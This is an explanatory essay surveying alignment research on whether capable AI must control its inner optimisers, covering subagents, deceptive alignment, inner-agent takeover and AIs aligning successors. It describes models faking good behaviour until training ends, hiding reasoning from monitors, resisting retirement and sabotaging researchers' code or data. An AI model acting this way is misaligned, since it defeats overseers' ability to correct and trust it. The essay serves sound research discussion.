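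Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, is about agents composed of other agents, such as corporations made up of departments. Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents. He counts a group as a superagent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict what it does, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The members shape what the corporation does, and the corporation may in turn aim to make its employees more loyal. A superagent can also gain agency at its subagents' expense. Kulveit thinks individual minds vary in this respect too. Some people run something like an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motivations, whereas he tries to get his own desires to cooperate.

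One commenter asked if the alignment of the agents at the top was still the key question. Kulveit answered that the top layer need not be the more powerful one. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, has a little agency as a group, though its members are far more capable than it is. This shows that a superagent can exist without controlling its subagents, but a tea society isn't highly capable. States and corporations would be better evidence, and they work hard to keep their members in line. Kulveit expects the first AGI to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. He also says nobody has a good mathematical theory of such systems, which would need to treat agents at every level as the same kind of object and describe conflicts between levels. So his view is more a research programme than an argument about how much control a capable system needs.

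Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a different kind of system with no central controller. It proposes a model called comprehensive AI services and argues against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. According to Shah's (2019) summary post, superintelligence would come from a vast collection of specialised services, each optimised for a bounded task such as translation or medical diagnosis. AI research would also be a service, so the collection could improve quickly. In a talk at the conference EA Global (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Some services in this model may be agents, but the system produces them and they do not control it.

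In Drexler's account, human goals and preferences guide the services. People decide what to build and which services to use, so the account is a poor example of capability without control. It does challenge the idea that a generally capable system needs a central AI that keeps all the others on its plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted the AI of the time quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated.

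Demski and Garrabrant had considered something similar on a small scale. A house-building agent could search for ways to make stairs without creating a part whose goal is to make stairs. But they argued that any optimisers the search found would have an incentive to become agents. A service assigned a bounded task may still contain an optimiser whose goal goes beyond that task.

### Committees, markets and contracts

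In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth questions whether a consistent system needs a single goal. He offers a counterexample to the familiar argument that a system will waste resources or let others exploit it unless it acts as if it were maximising one utility function (a score for every possible outcome). A committee of two chooses pizza toppings, and each member can veto any change. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so they won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Nobody can drain their money by leading them through a circle of trades, yet no utility function describes their choices.

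Wentworth generalised this to any system that has finitely many options and whose preferences never go round in a circle. Such a system can be represented as a committee that changes course only when no member objects. He argued that financial markets work in a similar way, because traders accept only the deals that suit them. No one gives the members of such a system their goals, and the veto rule alone is enough to make the system's choices consistent.

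Wentworth changed his mind four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where he and a co-author credited the alignment researcher Nate Soares with convincing him that the committee does waste something. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* adds the missing condition that a system counts as maximising a utility function only if it also doesn't pass up free money.

The new post describes two friends, John and David, who share a pizza. John scores pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David scores anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so they keep what they have, and John averages 1.5 and David 2. If each agrees in advance to give up that veto, they get anchovy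 half the time and pepperoni the other half, and John averages 2 and David 2.5.

When one kind of offer is much more common than the other, this bargain might leave one of them worse off. They can fix that by giving up each veto only with some probability, chosen so that they eat anchovy as often as before and eat pepperoni in place of some of the mushroom. The post argues that parts with separate goals therefore have an incentive to make contracts until they behave like a single utility maximiser.

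That conclusion is controversial. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley, whose work on incomplete preferences had prompted the post, proposed that an agent should reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every score and better on one. It may choose freely among the rest. Such an agent avoids the waste and never has to rank anchovy against pepperoni in general. Wentworth replied that it would have to know in advance which trades it would be offered, which real agents seldom do. The contract argument also has gaps, some of which the post acknowledges. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no bargain that both want. The model also assumes that they keep their promises.

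The retraction has limited bearing on the control requirement. If it is right, a capable system will tend towards a single goal, but that goal will come from a bargain among the system's parts, not from the system as a whole setting goals for them, and it may be one that no designer intended. Both posts are also about consistency, which is a much weaker property than capability. A committee that never agrees to do anything can't be exploited, but it can't accomplish anything either.

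### Power without much rationality

Perhaps a system doesn't even have to be consistent to be powerful. David Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, discussed the idea that AI systems become more rational, meaning they act more like agents with goals, as they become more intelligent. In the comments he claimed that a system needn't be very rational to pose a significant risk to humanity's survival, and could just be a very powerful replicator or optimiser. His extreme example was a hypothetical "grey goo" that can use any matter to copy itself once a minute, which would consume the Earth in less than a day if transport were no obstacle.

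Shah answered that intelligence is the main thing to worry about because AI developers are trying hard to increase it. Nobody is trying to build the fastest possible replicator. Krueger then gave a more realistic version, in which an AI that was superhuman in a small fraction of the facets of intelligence could outmanoeuvre people strategically while being less rational than a human.

Krueger was talking about risk, and his first example, grey goo, has no general capability. His second, an AI that excels in a small fraction of the facets of intelligence, comes closer to it but might still fail at most difficult tasks. His point therefore does not refute the claim that general capability requires control of internal optimisers, though it is one more reason not to find that claim very reassuring.

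### How much control is enough

A defender of the control requirement can reply that most of these examples show capable systems using control rather than doing without it. Bounds, checks and markets are forms of control, since somebody has to set the time limit, build the narrow channel, count the votes and enforce the contracts.

Whether that answer works depends on what counts as control. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* distinguishes managing a part, with tools such as sandboxes and kill switches, from trusting it because it was selected for virtues such as honesty. Someone can manage a part without knowing or choosing its goal, but that isn't control in the sense used so far. For example, the coder behind a narrow channel and the employee who works only for the pay are both managed, but the system around them hasn't set their goals.

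One could define control broadly, as anything that stops the parts from ruining the whole. The control requirement then becomes very hard to deny, since a system whose parts ruin its work does not get much done. But it also becomes less informative, because a system could meet it even if most of its parts had goals of their own and were held back only by limits suited to their present abilities.

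So the disagreement is largely about how much control a capable system needs, and over what. Suppose each step of a project must go right 99.9% of the time. A single helper may then go wrong once in a thousand steps. If three helpers decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, each may go wrong about 18 times in a thousand. The manager can be far less strict about each helper's goal, but it has to be strict about independence. A single cause that misleads all three helpers once in a thousand steps would be enough to reach the error limit.

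## The case that an inner optimiser could become the capable agent

A commenter on *Doom doubts* replied to the post's claim about superintelligence by arguing that an AGI could become superintelligent through an inner alignment failure. The commenter's reason was that the inner optimiser could solve the inner alignment problem for itself while refusing to serve the goal people had set.

1. Training produces an optimiser inside the system, and its goal is not the intended one.
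2. This optimiser gains a large influence over what the system does, perhaps because it is the part that makes the system good at its work.
3. As it becomes more capable, it has to delegate, and it manages to keep its own searches and helpers on its own goal.
4. It becomes a superintelligence. Things go as planned, but the plan belongs to the inner optimiser.

According to the reply, the winning agent directs its own parts, which is enough to meet the control requirement for a highly capable system, but it doesn't serve the intended goal. *Doom doubts* set aside whether people would like the superintelligence's plan, so the reply doesn't quite contradict it. But the post also relied on the AI as an ally against rogue agents, and people would not have that ally if a rogue agent had become the AI. The commenter similarly objected that the post assumes an aligned AGI, when inner alignment is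 one of the obstacles to getting one.

The commenter also doubted that the whole system must have far more power than any agent inside it. Current deep-learning systems such as GPT aren't built that way, and someone would have to design one that was. Another commenter saw this as a security problem. Developers mostly don't intend or expect a mesa-optimiser to be there, and with enough leeway it might hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking computation, even from someone monitoring the network.

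Suppose the research manager's network contains a search that scores plans by how much the laboratory will rely on the manager afterwards. At first the search only slightly influences how the manager divides up projects. Its plans work well, so further training gives it more influence, until it determines what all three helpers do. The manager is now excellent at running projects, but it will never report that a project doesn't need it.

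### Evolution and humans

At least one selection process has produced a capable optimiser with goals that differ from the objective it was selected for. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimiser whose objective is roughly genetic fitness, and human brains as mesa-optimisers. Plants carry out responses that evolution selected in advance, whereas humans search for plans of their own. Humans can therefore do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers, and can also decide not to have children.

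Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a highly capable agent that wants others. This supports the claim that training can produce an optimiser with the wrong goal. It offers little evidence about whether such an optimiser could displace a goal that a system already had, because evolution had no plan for humans to overthrow, and humans weren't sub-optimisers in a larger agent that was trying to reproduce. Hubinger and colleagues call the example an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

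### Good behaviour as a means

If errors compound over long tasks, an optimiser with the wrong goal should spoil the system's work, and training should weaken or correct that optimiser. But an optimiser that understands its situation can avoid this by doing good work for as long as that serves its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, where the model serves the base objective during training only because that helps it achieve a different goal later.

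In one example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The robot knows that it will have two training episodes, followed by three in which nothing can change it. If it goes to B during training, the training process gives it the goal of reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and then to B in the other three, it does three times as well by its own standard.

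The robot has to care enough about the later episodes, though. Suppose it gives each episode a fraction *d* of the weight of the one before. Going to B immediately is worth 1, and waiting is worth

$$d^2 + d^3 + d^4,$$

which exceeds 1 only if *d* is above about 0.68. A less patient robot goes to B in the first episode and training corrects it.

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's goal must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The model must also know that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end. They distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. The second condition could arise in ordinary use. For example, a model that forecasts the prices of technology shares might read about current AI methods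 for its work and learn about its own situation from them.

Once a model stops acting on its own goal during training, that goal hardly affects its output, so training does little to change it. Training may still make the model better at inferring the base objective and at judging when to abandon that objective. The demands of long tasks may therefore not filter out misaligned optimisers. A deceptive optimiser could go through a thousand 100-step projects without once departing from the base objective, and its record would look the same as that of a well-controlled optimiser.

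### Skills and goals may generalise differently

Soares gives a reason to expect an AI's goals to go wrong even if no model deceives anyone beforehand. He thinks many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. Good capabilities therefore form something like an "attractor well", which draws in any system that gets close enough. But the well does not determine what the system optimises for, and nothing similar pulls that goal towards what people want.

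He imagines a team that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to follow goals in plain English, accept shutdown, and answer moral questions well, so the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities start to work far outside its training situations, a change that Soares calls a "sharp left turn". In the new situations, its training against wishful thinking still holds, but its training to accept shutdown fails because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Humans are again the precedent. When they became able to understand genetic fitness, they didn't start to eat and have sex for its sake, and they invented condoms.

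If these general lessons include how to control one's own parts, Soares's account closely matches the reply to *Doom doubts*. A system would gain control over its sub-optimisers as it became capable, and would use that control for whatever goal it had.

*Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, in a version its author no longer endorses, objects to the human precedent, arguing that it arose because evolution was billions of times less powerful than the learning a person does in one lifetime, and that AI training won't repeat those circumstances. Gradient descent does have an advantage over evolution, because it can correct a network repeatedly while it learns, whereas evolution can't adjust a person partway through life. But gradient descent corrects only what affects the score, so it protects much better against clumsy misalignment than against deceptive misalignment.

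Soares accepts that developers who can foresee the difficulty have a better chance than natural selection had. His argument's bigger weakness is that it is hard to test in time. He doesn't consider a language model's good answers to moral questions much evidence either way, and he admits that people who are sceptical now may well stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the levels.

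### Agents inside a predictor

Some researchers think the same problem could arise in an ideal learner. A Bayesian predictor keeps many hypotheses, gives each a weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised version, the hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. Some of those programs would contain agents. Such an agent might predict accurately to keep its program's weight, then make a false prediction when that suited its aims.

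Demski describes the general problem in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). A rich set of hypotheses contains some harmful optimisers, and some of those will score very well. A powerful search keeps only the hypotheses that score very well, so it may return a harmful one. Demski thinks people pay too much attention to the stories about evolution and deception, which only illustrate the problem. He thinks the underlying problem is that nobody knows how to rule out harmful optimisers.

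Demski doubts that a preference for short programs would rule out harmful ones. A harmful program must represent a goal and a way of planning as well as predict the world, which could make it longer. But if the world contains agents, any good predictor already has to describe goals and planning, and the harmful program can reuse that description. It may even be possible to turn any honest program into a treacherous one by inserting a fairly short piece of code.

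If the inserted code takes 20 bits, the treacherous program starts with about a millionth of the honest program's weight. While the two make identical predictions, that ratio stays the same and the honest program dominates. But no realistic hypothesis is right about everything. Each time the treacherous program gives twice as much probability to what happens as the honest program does, its relative weight doubles, and after a net gain of twenty doublings the two have equal weight. In this example, the agent takes over the predictor by predicting better than the honest program.

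A predictor may also contain an agent simply because it has to predict one. In the comments on Demski's post, Wentworth imagines a Dr Nefarious who wants to manipulate people through their model of him. Any answer the model gives about what he will do gives him influence over them, unless it is too uninformative to be useful. Wentworth regards this as a failure of outer alignment, because nobody has worked out what a good predictor ought to do here. He argues that if people specified the objective, the data and the starting weights correctly, the only inner problem left would be agents that exploit an imperfect search. Demski replied that a problem can be both inner and outer. Either way, a capable system cannot just leave such agents out, since a research manager that could not model a dishonest supplier, for example, would be worse at its job.

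### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen proposed as a remedy that a system learning to imitate a human demonstrator should ask for help whenever plausible models of the demonstrator disagree about probabilities. The underlying paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. The imitator's requests for help also quickly become rare.

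*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes an imitator that keeps only the models with enough weight, gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose the research manager is imitating a project leader who must either repeat a test or publish. One honest model gives these options 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. A third model contains an agent that wants publication, and gives them 10% and 90%. The manager then repeats the test with probability 10%, publishes with probability 30%, and asks the leader the other 60% of the time. If the first model is right about the leader, the third can only make the manager ask more often. It cannot raise the probability of publishing without asking above the leader's own 30%.

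Demski had heard many people discuss this kind of algorithm with much less optimism, and he raised five objections. Consulting a hundred hypotheses takes a hundred times the computation of consulting one. Networks from one training method will probably share their faults, so a hundred of them may offer little more protection than one. The method also needs an honest hypothesis that always predicts at least as well as its harmful rivals, which he thinks is unrealistic even for imitation. The system may take uncomputably long to settle on the right hypothesis, so a human would have to stay on call indefinitely. Finally, a harmful hypothesis can still control when the system asks for help, and could make a self-driving car stop to ask just as it needs to swerve. Demski considers this last objection decisive, because controlling the timing of questions is enough to affect the world.

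If a method like Cohen's worked, inner misalignment might be a fault of poor learning, and better learners would have less of it. That would support the control requirement, since systems would gain control of their inner optimisers as they became more capable. But the neural networks in use don't have error bounds of this sort, and gradient descent normally produces one trained model, not a ranked list of alternatives. Developers also have strong reasons to prefer the most efficient training method even if it offers no guarantees, so the most capable system might come from a method without them.

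Cohen later found a weakness in using imitators as a basis for further training. Developers often take an imitator, train it further for reward, and penalise it for departing from what the original imitator would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that a Bayesian imitator in an unfamiliar situation must assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. Simple behaviour should be especially hard for it to rule out, and the policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple. Further training can then amplify those policies, even if the imitator contains no hidden agent.

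Pure imitation may be much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including the argument from deceptive alignment, and conclude that all six are flawed.

### Whether training would remove the extra optimiser

An inner agent with its own goal has to spend some computation on deciding whether to cooperate, so training that penalised wasted computation might remove such agents. Paul Christiano's *Open question* poses a precise version of this idea. It asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning an agent that solves the problem only because this happens to suit its own aims.

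Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task could not contain an inner optimiser, or "daemon". If a daemon reasons at length about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning and simply predict well every time. But he saw that this would be difficult to prove, because the daemon's workings might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to cut.

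Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit that performs a set of tasks can be deceptive if the tasks are varied enough. Take a circuit that must classify images according to whatever examples it receives. The smallest circuit that handles all such tasks may be one that trains a second model and then runs it. Minimising the circuit minimises the learning procedure but not necessarily the model that the procedure finds, so that model can be deceptive. The argument assumes that tasks like this exist, and that for at least one of them the smallest learning procedure produces a deceptive model.

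One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception, or the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows that a question about many tasks is equivalent to a question about one, but doesn't answer either one. Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn when it could have the best policy built in. Hubinger answered that a table of answers grows with every new problem, while a learning algorithm doesn't. The commenter agreed about tables when the possible inputs are unlimited, but still expected a collection of good direct methods to beat learning.

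None of this settles what real training does. Christiano himself thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simple solutions as well as fast ones. An ordinary network of fixed size also does about the same amount of arithmetic on an input whether or not some of that arithmetic serves a hidden goal. The hidden goal puts the network at a disadvantage only if it takes up capacity that would have improved the score, and in a very large network a quick check on whether training has ended would take up almost none. Limiting how fast a program can compute would not necessarily help either. Demski gives the example of an AI traffic control system that has to run for years, which would allow a harmful program to spread its dangerous computation thinly over that time.

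### Misalignment that people might want

Another commenter on *Doom doubts* questioned whether anyone should want perfect inner alignment. An agent that truly pursued its reward would seize control of the reward signal as soon as it could, a behaviour researchers call wireheading. People who learn that they could in principle do this to their own brains don't abandon their other goals to try. The commenter concluded that humans are misaligned with their own reward systems by default and that this is closely tied to how human values work.

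Alex Turner makes a similar argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), describing complete inner alignment as unnecessary, unnatural and very hard to achieve. He compares human values with the brain's reward circuitry, not with evolution. By that standard, parents who care about their child, rather than about the pleasant feelings the child gives them, are an inner alignment failure that few people would want to correct.

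So an inner optimiser with its own goal need not be a disaster. But the comparison is less encouraging for designers than it looks, because human values seem good to humans, who are the inner optimisers in this example. Designers are in the position of the reward circuitry, and they would need some way to ensure that the goal that emerged was acceptable to them.

### Which system is the capable one?

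Suppose the search inside the research manager has taken over, and every helper now works to make the laboratory rely on the manager. The manager still seems to be the same system, because it runs on the same computers with the same network and helpers, and only the goal it pursues has changed. If so, it became highly capable by losing control of one of its parts. This would refute the claim that a system must control its parts at every stage on the way to high capability, though it may still need that control to remain highly capable.

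The claim that a highly capable AI must control its inner optimisers predicts something only if its defenders say beforehand which system they mean. Otherwise, they could respond to a takeover by saying that the search is the capable agent and the rest of the network is its tool. The requirement would then survive, because the original manager failed to control its parts and never became highly capable, while the search succeeded. If the winner always counts as the real system, no takeover could ever be a counterexample. A laboratory would most likely mean the machine it bought, since that is what it can switch off.

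Often the manager would have had no earlier goal for the inner optimiser to displace. If training made this search the network's first and only planner, the manager just never adopted the base objective. That is an ordinary failure of inner alignment in the whole model, and it is probably what the commenter meant, since "inner optimiser" usually refers to the trained network. Such a model can fully meet the control requirement. In a full takeover, part of a system would displace a goal the system already had, and the existing arguments give much less reason to expect that.

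A takeover could also stop halfway, with the search directing some of the helpers and older habits directing the others. Such a manager would have two aims, and compounding errors would count against it. It might be hard to tell from outside how far the takeover had gone. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the goal a model's behaviour appears to serve from the goal it actually uses in its search. An observer who judged only by behaviour would say that the robot on the grid was aiming at corner A until the third episode and at corner B from then on, although its goal had been B from the start.

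## Whether an AI would build successors it cannot align

Suppose the research manager could design a replacement much better than itself at running projects. The control requirement doesn't strictly cover successors, but the manager would again have to give an optimiser the right goal, and this time it might not be able to correct a mistake. A replacement with a different goal could take over the laboratory's computers and switch the manager off, so a sensible manager might decide not to build it.

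Several writers have argued that an AI clever enough to see the risk of building successors it cannot align would not build them. If they are right, the control requirement gains some indirect support, because an AI that could not align its successors would choose to stay at its present level of capability, even if it never failed at a long task. Barnett similarly expected competent optimisers to avoid creating rivals.

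### Gans's paperclip maker

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) built a formal model of this argument. The model starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make them.

The model has a large population of people and one AI. Each person owns some resources and has a strength *s*, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). Anyone can take everything weaker people own without losing anything, and people cannot band together. The AI cares only about paperclips. If it is stronger than everyone and could still make more paperclips with the last unit of resources, it takes everything.

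A new AI would not be that strong, so Gans next lets it buy strength. Let *f*(*s*) be the resources that people of strength *s* own, and *c*(*y*) the cost of reaching strength *y*. The AI chooses *y* to maximise what it has left for paperclips:

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the cost of the extra strength needed to take them, that is, while *f*(*y*) is greater than *c*′(*y*). Suppose *f*(*s*) is 10 for everyone and *c*(*y*) is 4*y*². The marginal cost of strength never rises above 8, so the AI raises its strength to 1, takes 10 units, spends 4 and keeps 6. If strength cost 10*y*² instead, the AI would stop at 0.5 and the stronger half of the population would keep their property. The AI must also fund each increase from what it has already taken, so its first step has to be free.

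In this version the AI strengthens itself directly. Gans's main result instead depends on the assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, because specialists learn faster, and that gaining power requires capabilities specific to that task. Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI, which has a strength of 0, can become dangerous only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in power.

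Gans says that an agent faces a control problem when it can switch on an AI that has different interests from the agent, is more powerful than the agent, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker than the agent hold in total. The power specialist meets all three conditions. It would use the resources it took to gain more power and leave the paperclip AI with nothing. The paperclip AI can make some paperclips with resources it gets by trade, so it never switches the specialist on.

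The paperclip AI would switch on a research AI that looked for better ways to make paperclips, because the research AI has no power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI would not switch on a power specialist, for the same reason the paperclip AI would not. Gans concludes that such AIs could get resources only through voluntary trade and would leave people no worse off.

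Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI told the specialist to hand over what it seized, the specialist would keep running and gathering power in case somebody needed more, because it could never be certain that it had finished and switching off is irreversible. This shows that the paperclip AI would get less than it wanted, but not that it would get nothing. If trade brought the paperclip AI 1 unit, and the specialist would seize 10 and hand over 2, the paperclip AI would do better to switch the specialist on.

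The result depends on the first assumption. If an AI can become more powerful while remaining a single agent that keeps its original goal, the model returns to the earlier case, in which the AI may take everything. Gans acknowledges this and leaves open whether an AI can ensure that its improved self keeps that goal.

### The same goal in a better system

The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues for a similar conclusion without assuming either that improvement needs separate power specialists or that an AI could never solve alignment. He considers an AI, AI1, that tries to build a more capable system, AI2, with the same goal.

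AI1 could give AI2 a copy of the objective function that trained AI1, the formula that scored its behaviour, and still end up competing with AI2. Having the formula as code seems to give AI1 an advantage over people, whose values are vague. But if the formula counts only the paperclips that AI1 makes, AI2's copy would count only the paperclips that AI2 makes, and the two would compete for steel.

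AI1 could have both systems share one formula, or it could train itself further and so become AI2. Salib thinks both approaches still fail because of goal misgeneralisation. If training often rewarded AI1 for bending wire into paperclips, AI1 may have come to value bending for its own sake. AI2 might discover that casting paperclips in a mould is faster, and come to value casting. AI2 would score better on the formula, but AI1 would regard it as a failure. AI1 also cannot copy its real goal into AI2, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

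The research manager could have the same trouble aligning a successor. If the manager had learned to look for the most-cited view, a successor trained on the same answer key might learn to look for the truth instead. The laboratory would be pleased with that result, but the manager would have built a rival whose goal conflicts with its own.

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short post from 2023, draws a bolder conclusion from the same idea than Salib, who claims only that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. The post argues that an agent about as intelligent as a person would not improve itself unless it could guarantee that the new version shared its goals. If so, a misaligned AI could not rapidly become more powerful unless people managed to build one that could solve alignment for itself.

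### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether an AI would build a successor it cannot align depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk in a more capable successor, improving itself, and aligning the improved version.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align |
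| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because the abilities seem to build on one another. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must be good at machine-learning research, and it must know that it has goals and that a better system could pursue goals more effectively. That knowledge is most of what it needs to see the danger. Alignment should come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goal than with the right one.

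Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the choice is left to the AIs. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did. Scenarios in which alignment comes before self-improvement look more dangerous, but he argues that they are likely only if aligning AI is easier than improving it. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon be able to align it too.

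The ranking seems plausible, but it is weak evidence of whether an AI that understands the risk will act on it. Salib observes that most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, and that GPT-4 could explain them, including the version in which one AI threatens another. AI developers can follow them too, yet they have continued to develop AI.

### Copies and faster machines

An AI can become more powerful without designing a new mind. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* argues that AGI systems will want to preserve their goals as their abilities grow. A commenter on the post pointed out that these systems can run more copies of themselves. Each copy starts with the same goal as the original, and a thousand copies working as research managers could get through far more projects than one.

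Salib doubts that copying is safe for the AI. If AI1's goal is to maximise the metal that AI1 bends, a copy with the same self-centred goal would compete with it. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself. This argument is less convincing for agents that developers train in teams and reward for a joint result. He also points out that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often act in ways that differ from their members' goals. Another commenter on the post warned that copies may be much more like separate beings than one would expect.

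Another commenter thought that AIs would choose slow methods of improvement, such as learning or acquiring computers, over creating new versions of themselves. The commenter expected this to slow progress and to give an AI that meant to turn on people more reason to wait until society depended on it. Salib agrees that better hardware carries relatively little risk for the AI. But the AI might have to do something conspicuous to get it, such as building a semiconductor factory. Running faster might by itself change the AI's goals. A simulated human brain that ran thousands of times faster than normal would find the physical world painfully slow and might come to care about different things.

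These difficulties are real, but smaller than that of giving a goal to a newly trained mind. Salib allows that people could reach something like superintelligence by running millions of human-level AIs that cooperate freely. So his plateau might apply to individual AIs while the collection as a whole kept getting more capable. The original question about control would then apply to the collection, with the copies as its parts, and would be whether it kept to one goal.

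### An easier target

An AI may also find alignment easier than people do. One commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* argued that two machine-learning runs probably produce minds much more like each other than like a human mind. If so, an AI that wants a successor with its own kind of goal is asking for something training tends to produce anyway, while people are asking for something much less typical.

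This reply has limits, since the bending and casting AIs could be alike in nearly every respect and still fight over the steel. But the AI can test itself and its successor in the same thousands of situations and compare their choices. People cannot check an AI against human values nearly as easily, because they disagree about those values and cannot copy themselves.

The post considers whether people could benefit from an AI that had not yet solved its own alignment problem. An AI about as able as a human researcher, and afraid to modify itself, might agree to work on alignment with people in return for some of what it wants. The post calls this a horrible idea in practice. The plan requires an AI with human-level ability in alignment research but no great talent for deception or hacking. And if the AI's alignment problem were easier than the human one, the AI would probably solve it first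 and then lose its main reason for staying weak.

### A risk worth taking

The 2023 post assumes that an AI would insist on a guarantee, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should accept a gamble if the odds are good enough. Let *V*₀ be what the AI expects to achieve as it is, and *V*₁ what a successor with the right goal would achieve. Let *p* be the chance that the successor has the right goal, and suppose that with the wrong goal it achieves nothing the AI values. Building the successor is then worthwhile if

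$$pV_1 > V_0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{V_0}{V_1}.$$

If the AI can get 1 unit by trade and an aligned successor would get it 6, building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of aligning it is more than one in six. If the successor would achieve a thousand times as much as the AI, a chance of just over one in a thousand is enough. So the difficulty of alignment deters such an AI only if its chance of success is too low for the possible gain. An AI with a modest goal would be more careful. For example, a manager that wants only to finish its report on the pipe coating gains almost nothing from a brilliant successor.

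*V*₀ might also be very small. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running a model once they develop a better one. He sees this as another reason for AIs to obstruct human research, for example by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data. But an AI that expects its developer to retire it next year also has little to lose by taking a risk on a successor of its own.

Some AIs may not care whether their goals change. In the discussion under *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, the post's author noted that people differ a great deal on this. Some are appalled by wireheading, and others think it would be wonderful. The author could not say how soon an AI would settle on stable goals, and thought it might first become considerably more powerful than humans.

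If several AIs compete, the careful ones could lose to those that accept some drift. Salib hopes AIs could coordinate better than people do, because there may be only a few at first and they might be able to show one another their code. He suggests the race between human developers may be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the others do. That would make agreement somewhat easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by going ahead whatever the others choose. Careful AIs might be in a similar position with one another. But an AI that doesn't mind drift has no reason to prefer holding back, and it could spoil the agreement for the others.

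### What the AI regards as a flaw

The goal changes discussed so far happen to an AI against its wishes. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect that an AI might also change its goals on purpose. They think AIs that can rework themselves probably will, and that each will fix whatever it regards as a flaw by the standards it has at the time.

Those standards may differ from people's. An AI with something like human curiosity might choose to replace it with an efficient calculation of what new information is worth. An AI with two conflicting drives would use its other drives to settle the conflict, and those could be just as strange. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if engineers managed to instil some humane goals, the AI might undo that work "in an afternoon".

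This makes it less likely that an AI will refrain from building a successor in order to preserve its present goal. An AI with a disordered mix of drives might see the change in goals as a repair and build the successor willingly. It also means that an AI that learned to control its successors would pass on whatever goals remained after its repairs.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Salib that today's AIs cannot understand their own weights, but they suggest that an AI might eventually work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. The maker could read and set the goal of such a successor, but it would still need to know its own goal before it could write it down.

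### Developers do the improving

Gans's paperclip AI decides whether to switch on a successor. In practice developers make that decision, and they may go ahead whatever the AI would prefer. Salib accepts this, and he distinguishes an AI that improves itself for its own ends from a tool that people use to improve AI. He thinks such a tool could be dangerous even if it had no notion of its own goals.

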